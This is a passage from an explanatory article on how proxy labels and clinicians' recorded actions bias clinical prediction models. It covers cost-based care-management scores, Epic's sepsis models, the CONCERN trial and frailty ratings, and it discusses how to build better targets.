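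The paper didn't name the manufacturer. New York State's health and financial regulators soon wrote to UnitedHealth, telling it to show that a program called Impact Pro was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. At a Senate Finance Committee hearing in February 2024, the chair, Wyden (2024), identified the maker as Optum, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, and complained that "there was nobody watching." Obermeyer (2024) told the committee that health systems around the world were using AI predictions to allocate care management. He also said it was unclear whether the original program was still on the market, KFF Health News' *The Health 202* reported. So the 84% reduction shows only that the repair works on the manufacturer's data, not that patients have benefited.

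Researchers have since developed ways to look for such problems before a model is used. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents a method called AEquity, which compares how well a model can learn each candidate label for different groups. The paper reports that 1,024 patients from the cost-for-need data, evenly divided by race, were enough to identify the least biased of the three targets. A hospital could collect a sample that small, but the method only compares labels that people have already proposed, so at least one of those must be good.

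Coston proposes a test that requires developers to name acceptable proxy outcomes and a forbidden outcome, which their model should not be predicting. The test recalibrates the model's scores for each outcome and compares the average errors. The model passes only if it predicts every acceptable proxy better than the forbidden outcome, by more than chance would explain. A hospital could name several measures of illness as acceptable proxies and high cost as the forbidden outcome. Failing the test doesn't prove that a model is invalid, because there may be too few data to tell. Coston illustrates the test with university admissions, where a model passed when the forbidden outcome was gender but failed when it was race.

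*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that such checks may not be enough, because a conventional check of construct validity would have approved cost as a reliable measure of how much care people use. That's true, but the hospital is trying to measure how much care people need. A validity check that named need as the construct and compared groups could have rejected cost, as the 2019 study did. Developers therefore have to write down the construct before they check anything.

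### Strokes that never reach the record

A diagnosis can have the same flaw as cost, even though it is less obviously about money. In a 2017 paper, *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer predicted which emergency patients would later have a stroke. The strongest predictors included a previous stroke, which makes medical sense, but also accidental injuries, colon cancer screening and sinusitis. The last three are unlikely to cause strokes, but they are common in the records of people who readily go to a doctor.

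A stroke enters the record only if someone notices the symptoms, the patient goes to hospital, and a doctor orders the right tests and makes the diagnosis. The model therefore predicted partly who would have a stroke and partly who would seek care for one.

Suppose 20 people in each of two groups of 1,000 have a stroke, and doctors diagnose 18 of them in the first group but only 12 in the second. A perfect model of the recorded diagnoses will put the risk at 1.8% in the first group and 1.2% in the second, although the true risk is 2% in both. A hospital that used these scores to decide whom to scan would favour the first group, whose strokes doctors were already finding more often. The training data would also label the ten people whose strokes doctors missed, eight of them in the second group, as not having had a stroke.

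A narrower label, such as severe stroke, might reduce the problem. People with a mild stroke may stay at home, but few people with a severe one do, so the model would probably learn less about who seeks care. However, it would be no use for preventing mild strokes. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that bias from mismeasured proxies is harder to detect than other algorithmic bias. In the stroke data, the clue was a list of predictors that made no medical sense, which researchers could not have seen if the model didn't reveal its predictors.

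### Death in place of palliative need

Deaths are much harder to miss than strokes. In 2017, Avati and colleagues at Stanford wanted to suggest patients for palliative care, which relieves pain and other burdens of serious illness. No field in hospital records shows who needs that care, so they used death as a proxy and trained a neural network on the records to predict which patients would die within 3 to 12 months.

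Here the label is mostly accurate, and it depends much less on whether the patient sought care than cost or a stroke diagnosis does. But as with the surprise question, dying soon is not the same as needing palliative care. Someone who dies suddenly of a heart attack may have had no symptoms to relieve, while a person with advanced Parkinson's disease may live for years with symptoms that a palliative team could treat.

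This mismatch can also cause label bias between diseases. Suppose that 60% of the cancer patients who need palliative care die within a year, compared with 20% of the dementia patients who need it. Even a model that predicts death within a year perfectly will give these dementia patients scores a third as high, on average, as those of the cancer patients. The arithmetic is the same as in the cost example, except that the groups differ in how quickly they die rather than in their access to care.

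How much harm this does depends on how the hospital uses the scores. A palliative care team that reviews everyone on the model's list can remove patients who don't need its help, but it can't add patients it never hears about. In the 2019 study, doctors likewise received no prompt to consider patients below the 55th percentile.

### When more inputs make a model worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that when the label is biased, adding an input to a model can improve its predictions of the proxy but worsen its predictions of the construct. Developers often give a model every input they have, expecting it to use the helpful ones and learn to ignore the rest, and with a biased label this approach can fail.

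In an invented example, half of a hospital's patients live nearby and half live far away. In each group, 50% of patients have a need of 4 and 50% have a need of 8, and each patient's need stays the same from year to year. A nearby patient's yearly cost in thousands of dollars equals their need, and a distant patient's equals half their need. Each year, luck adds $2,000 to a patient's cost, subtracts $2,000 or changes nothing, with equal probability.

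Among patients whose care cost $4,000 last year, the nearby ones must all have a need of 4, and their care will cost $4,000 on average next year. Half of the distant ones have a need of 4 and had an expensive year, and the other half have a need of 8 and had an ordinary year. The distant patients' average need is 6, but their care will cost only $3,000 on average next year.

If last year's cost is the model's only input, it gives all these patients the same score. Adding distance as an input improves the model's cost predictions, because the nearby patients will cost more, but the model then ranks those patients first even though they are healthier.

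The theorem generalises this. Let X be the existing inputs and Z the new one, and let R_X and R_XZ be the best predictions of the proxy without and with Z. Then

E[(R_XZ − Y*)²] − E[(R_X − Y*)²] ≥ −2 × E[Cov(R_XZ, Y* | X)]

The left side is how much the average squared error, measured against the construct, increases when developers add Z. The covariance on the right is negative if, among patients with the same X, those with higher scores tend to have lower need. The right side is then positive, so adding Z makes the predictions of need worse. In the example, the covariance is negative at every level of past cost that includes both nearby and distant patients.

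Under a further assumption about the form of the model, it follows that developers should leave out an input if, among patients who are otherwise alike, it is related to the proxy in one direction and to the construct in the opposite direction. They can check the relation to the proxy in their data, but they usually have to judge the relation to the construct from knowledge of how the health system works. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the construct for a small group of patients, which may be too few to train a model but enough to choose its inputs.

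The researchers tested the idea on an artificial dataset that Obermeyer's team had released, which imitates real patients' records to protect their privacy. Both models predicted future cost. One used 150 inputs, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographics. The smaller model identified more patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the following year, however many places the programme had. It also selected more Black patients for the programme. Because the researchers removed 22 inputs at once, the comparison doesn't show which of them made the larger model perform worse.

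Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also prove that extra inputs generally help when the proxy differs from the construct only by independent random noise, so the result above isn't a general argument for small models.

Deciding whether to include race as an input is especially difficult. Using the same artificial data, Mhasawade and colleagues trained a model to predict cost without race. White patients cost more than Black patients with the same score, which developers might see as a flaw to fix. Adding race as an input made costs at the same score roughly equal, but widened the gap in chronic conditions between Black and White patients with the same score. An auditor who used costs to check fairness would have approved the change, even though it moved sick Black patients further down the list.

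### Why developers settle for proxies

Many developers know that their target is imperfect. Guerdan and colleagues interviewed fifteen data scientists, who described balancing five criteria when choosing a target. They wanted it to be valid, but also easy to predict, simple to explain, affordable, and usable in other places.

The data scientists were more flexible about validity than about accuracy. Several had firm minimums for predictive performance, probably because it, unlike validity, can be summarised in one number. They would accept a less valid target if it made a project simpler or cheaper. One wanted to combine several measures of students' engagement but worried that engineers and product managers would distrust the result. Colleagues more readily accepted a single outcome that they regarded as "hard data".

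Some of the compromises were careful. A data scientist working on animal health found that vets had no precise definition of diabetes in dogs. The data scientist and the vets revised a definition 20 or 30 times, checking each time for misclassified animals, and stopped when about 10% of the labels were still wrong. Only one of the fifteen described giving up. That person had built an accurate model of coeliac disease, then realised that doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill, while the clinic wanted to use the model on everyone.

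Published research shows similar compromises. In *Burying the Lead* (2025), Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues reviewed ten papers from 2023 and 2024 on decision-support models that use the free text in patients' records. They worked out what each model would have to predict to meet its stated clinical goal and compared this with what it did predict. In three of the ten, the target didn't match the goal.

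| Clinical goal | What the model learned to predict | Why this falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Sort referrals to ear, nose and throat specialists by the official criteria | The priority that staff had given past referrals | Staff had not always followed the criteria |
| Detect depression that doctors miss during cancer treatment | Recorded depression | Patients whose depression doctors had missed counted as not depressed |
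| Choose the best treatment for low back pain | The treatment to which patients had been referred | Nobody had recorded whether the treatment worked |

In each case, the developers started with an existing dataset and found that getting a suitable one would take too much time or money. All three teams discussed the problem in their papers but carried on because the data could still serve another goal. The referral model could save staff time even if it didn't improve their decisions. The back pain project could use any consistent target to test whether an additional source of data improved accuracy.

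These are legitimate research aims, but the summaries didn't make the models' limitations clear. The abstract of the back pain paper described models "suggesting optimal treatments", although its authors acknowledged in the text that they couldn't tell which treatments were optimal. The other two summaries were accurate but left out the limitation. A hospital manager who read only the abstract of the depression paper wouldn't learn that the model had been trained to recognise the patients whom doctors already diagnose.

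Ten papers from one part of the field can't show how common invalid targets are. The figure of three in ten may also be too low, because Kernahan and colleagues had no access to the data and could find only the problems that were evident from the papers. If a team never noticed that its target was wrong, the target would have looked valid to them.

Buyers can also encourage the use of proxies. Obermeyer and colleagues note that the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used risk-scoring programs by how well they predicted cost. A company that switched its program to predicting illness would probably have scored worse.

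### When a proxy is good enough

Proxies have advantages. Cost data are easy to collect, and anyone with access to the bills can check the predictions against them a year later. A nurse's rating of need is harder to check, and another nurse might give a different one. The 2019 study was possible partly because the program had an explicit, recorded target that outsiders could compare with patients' health.

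Sometimes the proxy is also what the user wants to know. An insurer setting next year's budget needs to predict cost, including the effect of poor access. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a reasonable choice for care management too, since saving money was one of the programme's aims. But they point out that such programmes save money mainly by preventing crises that lead to emergency visits and hospital stays, while increasing spending on primary care and help at home. Avoidable cost would therefore have been a better target than total cost even for an administrator who cared only about savings.

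A proxy can still be good enough when the user wants to know something else, as long as its errors are unrelated to who the patients are. In the formula, this means that access is about the same for everyone competing for a place, or varies only by chance. Cost might work reasonably well among patients with the same illness who live in the same town and have the same insurance. Health systems often use cost to compare people whose access differs, which is much riskier.

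Developers can test this by measuring the construct for some patients. Liu and colleagues distinguish constructs that nobody can observe from those that someone could measure but hasn't, and they put detailed assessments of health needs in the second category. Two of the data scientists in the interviews used this approach, which Guerdan and colleagues call bridging. One wanted to know whether changes to a learning program helped poor readers but had proper test scores from only a few schools, so the data scientist used pupils' work in an early lesson to predict their reading ability and checked the predictions against those scores.

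An overall check like this isn't enough to detect label bias. Suppose 90% of the patients in the sample have full access and 10% have an access of 0.6. Cost will match need closely in the sample as a whole, so the check will look reassuring even though the model badly underestimates the need of the 10%. Developers have to compare need between groups among patients with the same score, and include enough people from the smaller groups to do so.

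Whether a rough proxy is acceptable also depends on the stakes. The data scientist with the reading program was willing to accept an imperfect measure because nobody's university place depended on it. A hospital might similarly accept a rough proxy for deciding who gets a leaflet, since the people it misses lose little. A rough proxy does more harm when it decides who gets a place in a programme with a waiting list, because each place given to the wrong patient is one that a sicker patient doesn't get.

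Kernahan and colleagues dispute the common defence that an imperfect model is better than nothing. They argue that a tool that only speeds up an existing process can also make that process's faults harder to change. Hospitals also rarely face a choice between the model and nothing. They could use a simpler rule, ask the nurses or train the model to predict a different outcome in the same data. The 2019 study compared three such outcomes, and switching between them made little difference to accuracy.

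The hospital with five places could start with cost as the target and have a nurse assess 200 patients, including some who live far away, some who have missed appointments and some who struggle with the bills. If patients in these three groups are sicker than others with the same score, as C, F and G suggest, the hospital will know that the cost target is biased and roughly by how much.

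## Models that learn from what clinicians do

Much of the clinical judgement in hospital data gets there without anyone asking clinicians for it. Suppose a nurse is worried one night by how a patient looks. She checks the patient's blood pressure more often than the schedule requires, writes a comment and calls a doctor. At 2 a.m. the doctor orders a lactate test and a blood culture, which tests for bacteria in the blood. A model that runs at 4 a.m. can use the extra measurements, the comment and the orders to predict that the patient will get worse, even if no results have come back.

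Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, call data that reflect clinicians' decisions "clinician-initiated". An unscheduled test order is one example, and it is sometimes more informative than the test result, which reflects the patient's body. They cite a finding that patients with abnormal white blood cell counts had better three-year survival, on average, than patients whose counts were normal but measured at unusual times.

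Clinicians' actions also supply labels. The Toronto model had to predict transfers to intensive care, which happen because a doctor decides on them. Similarly, a diagnosis code appears because someone made the diagnosis. When actions provide both the inputs and the labels, a model may learn to predict a clinician's next step from the previous one.

### How this differs from data leakage

In data leakage, a model gets information during training or testing that it won't have in use. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) gives the extreme case of predicting hospital deaths from all the data up to the moment of death. Such a model would do well on almost any measure but be useless. In a less obvious case, a prediction dated Monday uses a note written on Tuesday. Developers can prevent this by rebuilding each record as it stood at the time of the prediction.

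A record rebuilt as it stood at 4 a.m. would still include the woman's 2 a.m. orders, because they had already been placed. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, therefore treat this as a separate problem. (They are not the Yang team that reviewed surgeons' forecasts.) Using the orders is legitimate and may well make the model more accurate. But a hospital that wants a warning before anyone is worried can't rely on them, because nobody will have ordered anything yet.

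### Predicting death from the bill

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues used hospital bills to find out how much a model could predict from clinicians' actions. The bills covered 42.9 million stays of more than one day at 973 American hospitals between 2013 and 2018. A bill can show that a patient had a chest X-ray, two troponin tests (for heart damage) and an aspirin, but not the results of the X-ray or tests. The researchers trained neural networks on the first day's charges and information available at admission, such as demographics. They compared the networks' AUROCs with published results for models that used full records, including vital signs, test results and notes.

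| Outcome | First-day charges | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Predictions from the billing data were this accurate even though the data gave no reliable order of events within a day. "First day" also meant the calendar day, so a patient who arrived at 11.30 p.m. contributed only half an hour of charges. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that many models that use the full record may be "looking over clinicians' shoulders", and that a model should beat these figures before anyone claims it can guide a doctor's decisions.

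Whether 0.89 is close to 0.95 is debatable. The model with full records put 5% of pairs of patients in the wrong order, while the model with bills put 11%, more than twice the share. The two models also used data from different patients at different hospitals. A model with only demographic and admission details achieved most of the full-record performance, so clinicians' suspicions on the first day can't account for all of the accuracy. The study shows that clinicians' actions are enough for fairly good predictions, but not that the full-record models relied on them.

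A second experiment gives better evidence that the meaning of an action depends on what the doctor already believes. The researchers trained one model on all patients and another only on patients with heart attacks, then tested both on later heart attack patients. The specialised model did better, although it had far less data. Ordering a troponin test suggests that a doctor suspects a heart attack, but it gives little information about a patient already known to have had one.

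A model that relies on orders can also mislead the doctor who placed them. Suppose a doctor suspects a dangerous condition and orders a test, which comes back normal. She stops worrying, but the model may still rate the patient as high-risk because of the order. If she takes the rating as new evidence and orders more tests, she will be reacting to her own earlier suspicion.

### When sepsis begins

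In sepsis models, clinicians' actions can be part of both the inputs and the outcome being predicted. Researchers usually identify sepsis with a rule, and many use a consensus definition called Sepsis-3, which requires a suspected infection and failing organs. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) counted an infection as suspected if a clinician ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid and the patient got at least two doses of antibiotics, the first between 72 hours before the order and 24 hours after it. They counted organs as failing if the patient's SOFA score, which adds up points for problems in six organ systems, rose by two or more around the same time.

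If the woman on the ward gets her first antibiotics at 3 a.m. and her SOFA score is two points higher at 5 a.m., the record will put the onset of sepsis at 5 a.m., although her doctor suspected an infection three hours earlier. If the doctor had missed the infection and given no antibiotics, the record would show no onset, and her label would be wrong, like those of the patients with undiagnosed strokes.

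The recorded onset may also be too late to be useful. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians at three medical centres read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset, so a model that raises an alarm two hours before the recorded onset could still be five hours behind them. All eight patients had sepsis, so the survey doesn't show how often these clinicians would have treated patients without it.

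### Two versions of the same model

In 2018, the medical records company Epic released a sepsis model that included antibiotics among its inputs, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the model on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They identified sepsis using a combination of two definitions from American government agencies. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture before the patient met these criteria.

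The researchers took each patient's highest score from three periods. They also counted alerts at the hospital's own threshold.

| Predictions included | AUROC | Sepsis patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

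In the last row, 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, about the same share as among all patients, so flagging patients at random would have worked about as well. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that the model's data encoded clinicians' own belief that a patient might have sepsis, perhaps unintentionally. Epic replied that other organisations had published evidence that the model improved patients' outcomes, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

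The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 doesn't measure how much the model relied on clinicians, because removing later predictions also removes later vital signs and test results, and makes the model predict further ahead. Kamran and colleagues tested this with a simple model that didn't use clinicians' orders as inputs. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with 0.15 for the Epic model, so a large part of the Epic model's drop may have nothing to do with orders.

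Using each patient's highest score may also have lowered the AUROCs. Half the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours of arriving, but half of the other patients stayed for 86 hours or more. A patient who stays for days has many more chances to get one high score. This could help explain why the model did worse than guessing.

Epic released a second version in 2022, using a different algorithm that each hospital can tune on its own data. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. For predictions made before patients met the Sepsis-3 criteria, its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the systems. When the researchers excluded predictions made after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the range was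 0.80 to 0.90, and no system's AUROC fell by more than 0.03. In Michigan, where the original version had performed badly, it fell from 0.82 to 0.80.

The two studies used data from different years and different definitions of sepsis, so the redesign may not explain the whole improvement. But Wong and colleagues also ran the original model on their own patients, and the new one did better at every site, both before patients met the sepsis criteria and before clinicians' first orders. This is good evidence that a sepsis model can have predictive value before the first recorded sign of suspicion.

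The study is weaker evidence that the model can find sepsis that doctors would miss. It counted patients as having sepsis only if they eventually got a culture and antibiotics, so it couldn't count cases that clinicians never treated. The model was also in use during the study, and its alerts may have prompted some of the orders that created the labels. However, the rate of sepsis did not change when the hospitals switched to the new version from the old one, whose alerts they had already been using.

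Detecting sepsis early also produced false alarms at the hospitals. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours.

### Learning the rule instead of the disease

If a rule creates the label and the model's inputs include the measurements the rule uses, the model can simply learn the rule. Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler (2023), in *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling*, show this with data from 620 intensive care patients in Mannheim, Germany. They began with the liver part of the SOFA score, which depends only on the level of bilirubin in the blood. Levels up to 1.2 score 0, levels up to 1.9 score 1, and so on to a maximum of 4.

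A readable statistical model explained 26% of the variation in the score using several measurements other than bilirubin. When given bilirubin as well, it explained 100% and stopped using the other measurements. Its predictions changed in steps at bilirubin values of 1.2, 1.9 and the rule's other thresholds, so it had reproduced a scoring table that was already available.

A neural network with 43 inputs did the same, and was right 97% of the time on test data. When the researchers withheld bilirubin, it gave almost every patient a score of 0 and was right 76% of the time, roughly how often the true score was 0. A hospital that hadn't yet measured a patient's bilirubin would have got a reassuring score with no basis.

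Suspected infection was the decisive input for the full Sepsis-3 label. The researchers inferred it from the first antibiotics and the first blood culture, and adding it raised the variation explained from 6% to 98%. Nearly all of these patients had failing organs, so the label depended mainly on whether doctors had acted on a suspicion of infection. A model with this input would seem very good at diagnosing sepsis, but its predictions would reflect what the doctors had already done.

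These experiments matched inputs to labels at the same moment. A model that forecasts hours ahead can't copy the rule as exactly, because it doesn't yet have the later measurements, but it may have some of the data the rule uses, such as an antibiotic order from that morning. Hagmann and colleagues suggest a check that works even on a model whose workings are secret. Developers fit a simple, readable model to the original model's predictions and see whether one or two inputs reproduce them and make the rest irrelevant. If those inputs also appear in the definition of the label, the original model has probably learned the definition.

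### Nurses' charting as a measure of worry

So far, traces of judgement have looked like contamination. They can also be useful, because the person who reads a prediction may not be the person whose judgement went into it. Yang and colleagues express this mathematically. Let W be the outcome, B the clinician's assessment, A the actions that follow from it, V the model's other inputs and S the model's output. I(W; A | V) is the amount that A reduces uncertainty about W for someone who already has V. If A carries no information about W beyond what is in B and V, then it is possible that

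I(W; A | V) > 0 while I(W; S | V, B) = 0

The clinicians' actions improve the model, but its output adds nothing for someone who already has the other inputs and the clinician's assessment. The woman's nurse would learn nothing from such a model, but a doctor on another floor who hasn't spoken to the nurse could learn a great deal.

Earlier studies asked nurses to state their worry, but a system called CONCERN infers it from how they use the record. When nurses are uneasy, they take more measurements and write more than hospital policy requires. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, which sets out the theory behind the system, notes that other staff rarely look at these entries. Wan and colleagues add that nurses can find it hard to justify a concern based on subtle signs when the vital signs look normal. One of the developers recalled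 in CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients* that the mere existence of a white blood count at 2 a.m. was a strong signal.

The developers trained CONCERN on 217,166 hospital stays to predict whether a patient would deteriorate in the next 24 hours. Deterioration meant death, cardiac arrest, sepsis, a transfer to intensive care or a call to the rapid response team. The last two are clinicians' actions, so the system uses some signs of clinicians' judgement to predict others. Every hour it gives each patient a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list that all the doctors and nurses see when they log in.

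The trial took place in four hospitals in the northeastern United States, and *Nature Medicine* published it in April 2025. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) describe it in detail in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*. They randomly assigned 37 units to show the icon and 37 to continue as usual, for a year at each of two health systems. The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays.

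| Outcome | Units with the icon (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 | 265 | 0.64 |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.93 |
| Unexpected transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.25 |

A hazard ratio of 0.64 means that patients in units with the icon were 36% less likely to die at any given moment. Deaths fell from 0.95% to 0.55% of stays, which NEJM Journal Watch calculated as one fewer death for every 250 patients. The average stay fell from 172.7 to 157.9 hours. Rates of cardiac arrest and readmission did not differ significantly. The rise in transfers fits the intended mechanism, in which doctors learn of a nurse's concern sooner and move the patient in time.

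This is stronger evidence than any AUROC, because it concerns what happened to patients. But the death count should be read with some caution, because the trial counted a death only if it was the patient's first bad event. Someone who went to intensive care unexpectedly and died there counted as a transfer. Units with the icon had about 58 more transfers than they would have had at the usual-care rate. Even if all 58 patients had died, deaths would still have been about 75 below the number expected, so the extra transfers can't explain the whole difference.

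Rossetti and colleagues also excluded patients who received a do-not-resuscitate order before any bad event. If the icon prompted doctors to discuss such orders sooner, it would have removed some dying patients from the count in the units that used it. Because the trial compared the icon with no icon, it can't show whether an icon based on nurses' charting works better than one based on vital signs.

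The signal depends on nurses' habits, which may differ elsewhere. Yang and colleagues give an invented example in which a model's only useful input is whether a clinician acted, and half the patients have the condition. Clinicians' actions are right 90% of the time in one group of patients and 60% of the time in another. A model trained on equal numbers from both groups predicts a 75% chance of the condition when a clinician acts and 25% otherwise. Its Brier score is 0.11 in the first group and 0.26 in the second, which is slightly worse than predicting 50% for everyone. Clinicians act equally often in both groups, so a hospital that monitored only the number of actions would miss the problem.

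### Testing whether a model is ahead of clinicians

Developers often report how long before an event their model raised the alarm. Yang and colleagues point out that this lead time has two parts. Let t_AI be the time of the alert, t_E the time of the recorded event, and t_r the first recorded sign that clinicians had recognised the problem. Then

t_E − t_AI = (t_r − t_AI) + (t_E − t_r)

For the woman on the ward, the doctor's first order was at 2 a.m., the model's alert came at 4 a.m. and the recorded onset of sepsis was at 5 a.m. The model was two hours behind the doctor but one hour ahead of the recorded onset, because the sepsis was recorded three hours after the doctor's first order.

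A model can even predict a complication perfectly and still always raise the alarm later than the doctor. Suppose doctors worry about exactly those patients who will develop a complication, and order a test for each of them. A model that copies the orders will have an AUROC of 1 and raise every alarm before the complication, but it will never raise one before the doctor orders the test.

Yang and colleagues therefore ask developers to choose t_r in advance and test the model on predictions made before it. They call t_r a recognition proxy. It could be the time of the first note that mentions a suspicion, the first relevant order or the first treatment. None is ideal, because nurses and doctors may write notes late and some orders are routine. Codes are worse, because the definitions of some surgical complications involve fixed dates after the operation, which can be days after a surgeon first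 worried. Developers should repeat the analysis with other choices of t_r.

This is enough to claim that a model predicts an outcome before clinicians have acted. To claim that the model recognised a change already under way, developers would have to pass three further tests.

The first is to establish when the change became recognisable, without using the model, the later outcome or what clinicians did next. Reviewers could read a patient's record as it stood at several points in time and judge at each point whether the patient had departed from the expected course. For someone recovering from pancreatic surgery, they might see only the drain fluid, observations and blood results available by 6 a.m. on the third day. The sample has to include patients who turned out fine, and reviewers must not know which they are.

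In the second test, developers compare the model's probabilities with the reviewers' answers to check ranking, calibration and the number of false alarms. The third test concerns timing. Suppose reviewers of the woman's record say "no" at 11 p.m. and "yes" at 1 a.m., and the doctor's first order comes at 2 a.m.

| Time of the alert | What it would show |
|---|---|
| 10 p.m. | The model predicted a change that reviewers could not yet see |
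| Midnight | Unclear, because the change became recognisable at some point between 11 p.m. and 1 a.m. |
| 1.30 a.m. | The model recognised the change before the doctor's first order |
| 4 a.m. | The model was behind the doctor |

The proposal is an argument with worked examples, and its authors have not yet tried it on patients' data. It would be expensive, since experts would have to read many records at many different times. They would also disagree, as the Glasgow consultants did about six numbers. The tests also cannot fully separate the model from clinicians, so "before clinicians" can only mean before the chosen sign in the record. If the nurse takes extra blood pressure readings at midnight because she is worried, two hours before the first order, her worry will inform both the reviewers' judgements and the model's predictions.

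Epic's second version has met the basic requirement, with good accuracy before clinicians' first orders, but nobody has compared it with reviewers in this way. CONCERN's developers say it predicts deterioration up to 42 hours earlier than other warning systems. That doesn't show whether it is also ahead of the nurses whose charting it uses, though it doesn't need to be for its purpose.

Charting is less promising for the hospital with five places. A ward nurse sees her patients every few hours, and when she is worried about one, she takes extra measurements or writes anxious notes. Patient C has stopped coming to the clinic, so C's chart has neither. A model that relied on these signs would probably treat C as a patient nobody was worried about.

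## Building and testing a better target

If C's chart doesn't show how worried anyone was, the hospital can ask a nurse to telephone C and record a rating. This is the simplest way to get a missing label. Developers can also pool several raters' judgements, have clinicians compare patients in pairs, ask the patients themselves, or correct the recorded labels statistically. Or they can train on experts' estimates of outcomes that nobody could observe, as described earlier for patients in a coma after cardiac arrest.

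### Ratings on a scale

The Clinical Frailty Scale is an example of a rating that turns clinical judgement into a number. Frailty means having so little physical reserve that even a minor illness can do lasting harm. A clinician considers how an older patient was managing before the current illness, looks at a chart of short descriptions and pictures, and chooses a level from 1 (very fit) to 9 (terminally ill), without having to explain the choice.

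Researchers often measure agreement on such scales with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between patients. An ICC of 1 means perfect agreement. *Cross-cultural adaption and inter-rater reliability of the Swedish version* reports an ICC of 0.97 among 12 Swedish nurses who rated 10 written cases. In a Danish study, *Cross-sectoral inter-rater reliability of the clinical frailty scale*, 40 doctors and nurses rated 15 written cases, and the ICC within each professional group was between 0.81 and 0.90.

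Agreement is lower for real patients. Netland, Markussen and colleagues (2026), in *Frailty classification challenges in the emergency department*, studied 500 people aged 65 or over who came to a Norwegian hospital with suspected pneumonia. Nurses rated their frailty on arrival, mostly by talking to them and any relatives present. A doctor with training in geriatrics later rated the same people from their records, which often included a home-care service's report on what the patient could do. The ICC was 0.73. The two scores differed for half of the patients, and by more than one point for 11%. *Clinical Frailty Scale at presentation to the emergency department* reports similar agreement between triage staff and researchers for 850 patients, with a weighted kappa of 0.73, a measure that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

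Written cases probably produce better agreement because every rater has the same facts. At the bedside, those facts may be missing. In *Validation of the clinical frailty score (CFS) in French language*, a study in intensive care, for 6 of the 40 patients at least one rater couldn't give a score because nobody knew enough about the patient's health before admission. A hospital that wants better ratings might therefore gain more from giving its nurses the home-care report than from training them for longer.

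Missing facts can also bias the ratings. Nurses rated 297 patients as fit and 87 as frail. The Norwegian doctor changed 28 of the fit ratings to frail, but none of the frail ratings to fit. Of the patients whose category changed, 40% had been receiving care services, compared with 19% of the rest. If the doctor was right, the nurses underestimated frailty in people who were living at home with help, and a model trained on the nurses' ratings would do the same. That would be label bias, even though a clinician had assessed every patient in person.

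However, the doctor's ratings had their own biases. The doctor recorded the higher score when unsure between two, and could see which patients had later died.

The scale takes little training, since the Norwegian raters had only a brief introduction to it. But they agreed least about patients in the middle. The doctor agreed with 90% of the nurses' "frail" ratings and only 45% of their "prefrail" ones, which correspond to level 4. A hospital with few places would have trouble with these borderline patients. The scale also measures only frailty, which is just part of what makes someone need a weekly call, and researchers have validated it only for people aged 65 or over.

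### Pooling several raters

Suppose three nurses each rate every patient as high need or not. A majority vote counts the nurses equally, even if one is much more accurate than the others. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each rater's error rates even when nobody knows the right answers.

Their method treats the true label as a hidden variable. It starts with a guess at each patient's label, such as the majority vote. From these guesses, it calculates how often each nurse says "high need" for patients who seem to have it and for patients who don't. It then uses those rates to update the probability that each patient is in high need, giving more weight to the more accurate nurses. It repeats the two calculations until the numbers stop changing.

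For a patient with answers from several raters, the probability that the true label Y* is k is proportional to

P(Y* = k) × P(answer 1 | Y* = k) × P(answer 2 | Y* = k) × …

Suppose half of all patients are in high need, nurse 1 is right 90% of the time, and nurses 2 and 3 are each right 60% of the time. Nurse 1 says that G is in high need and the other two disagree. If G is in high need, the chance of getting these three answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If not, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability that G is in high need is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036), or 80%, although the majority vote is no.

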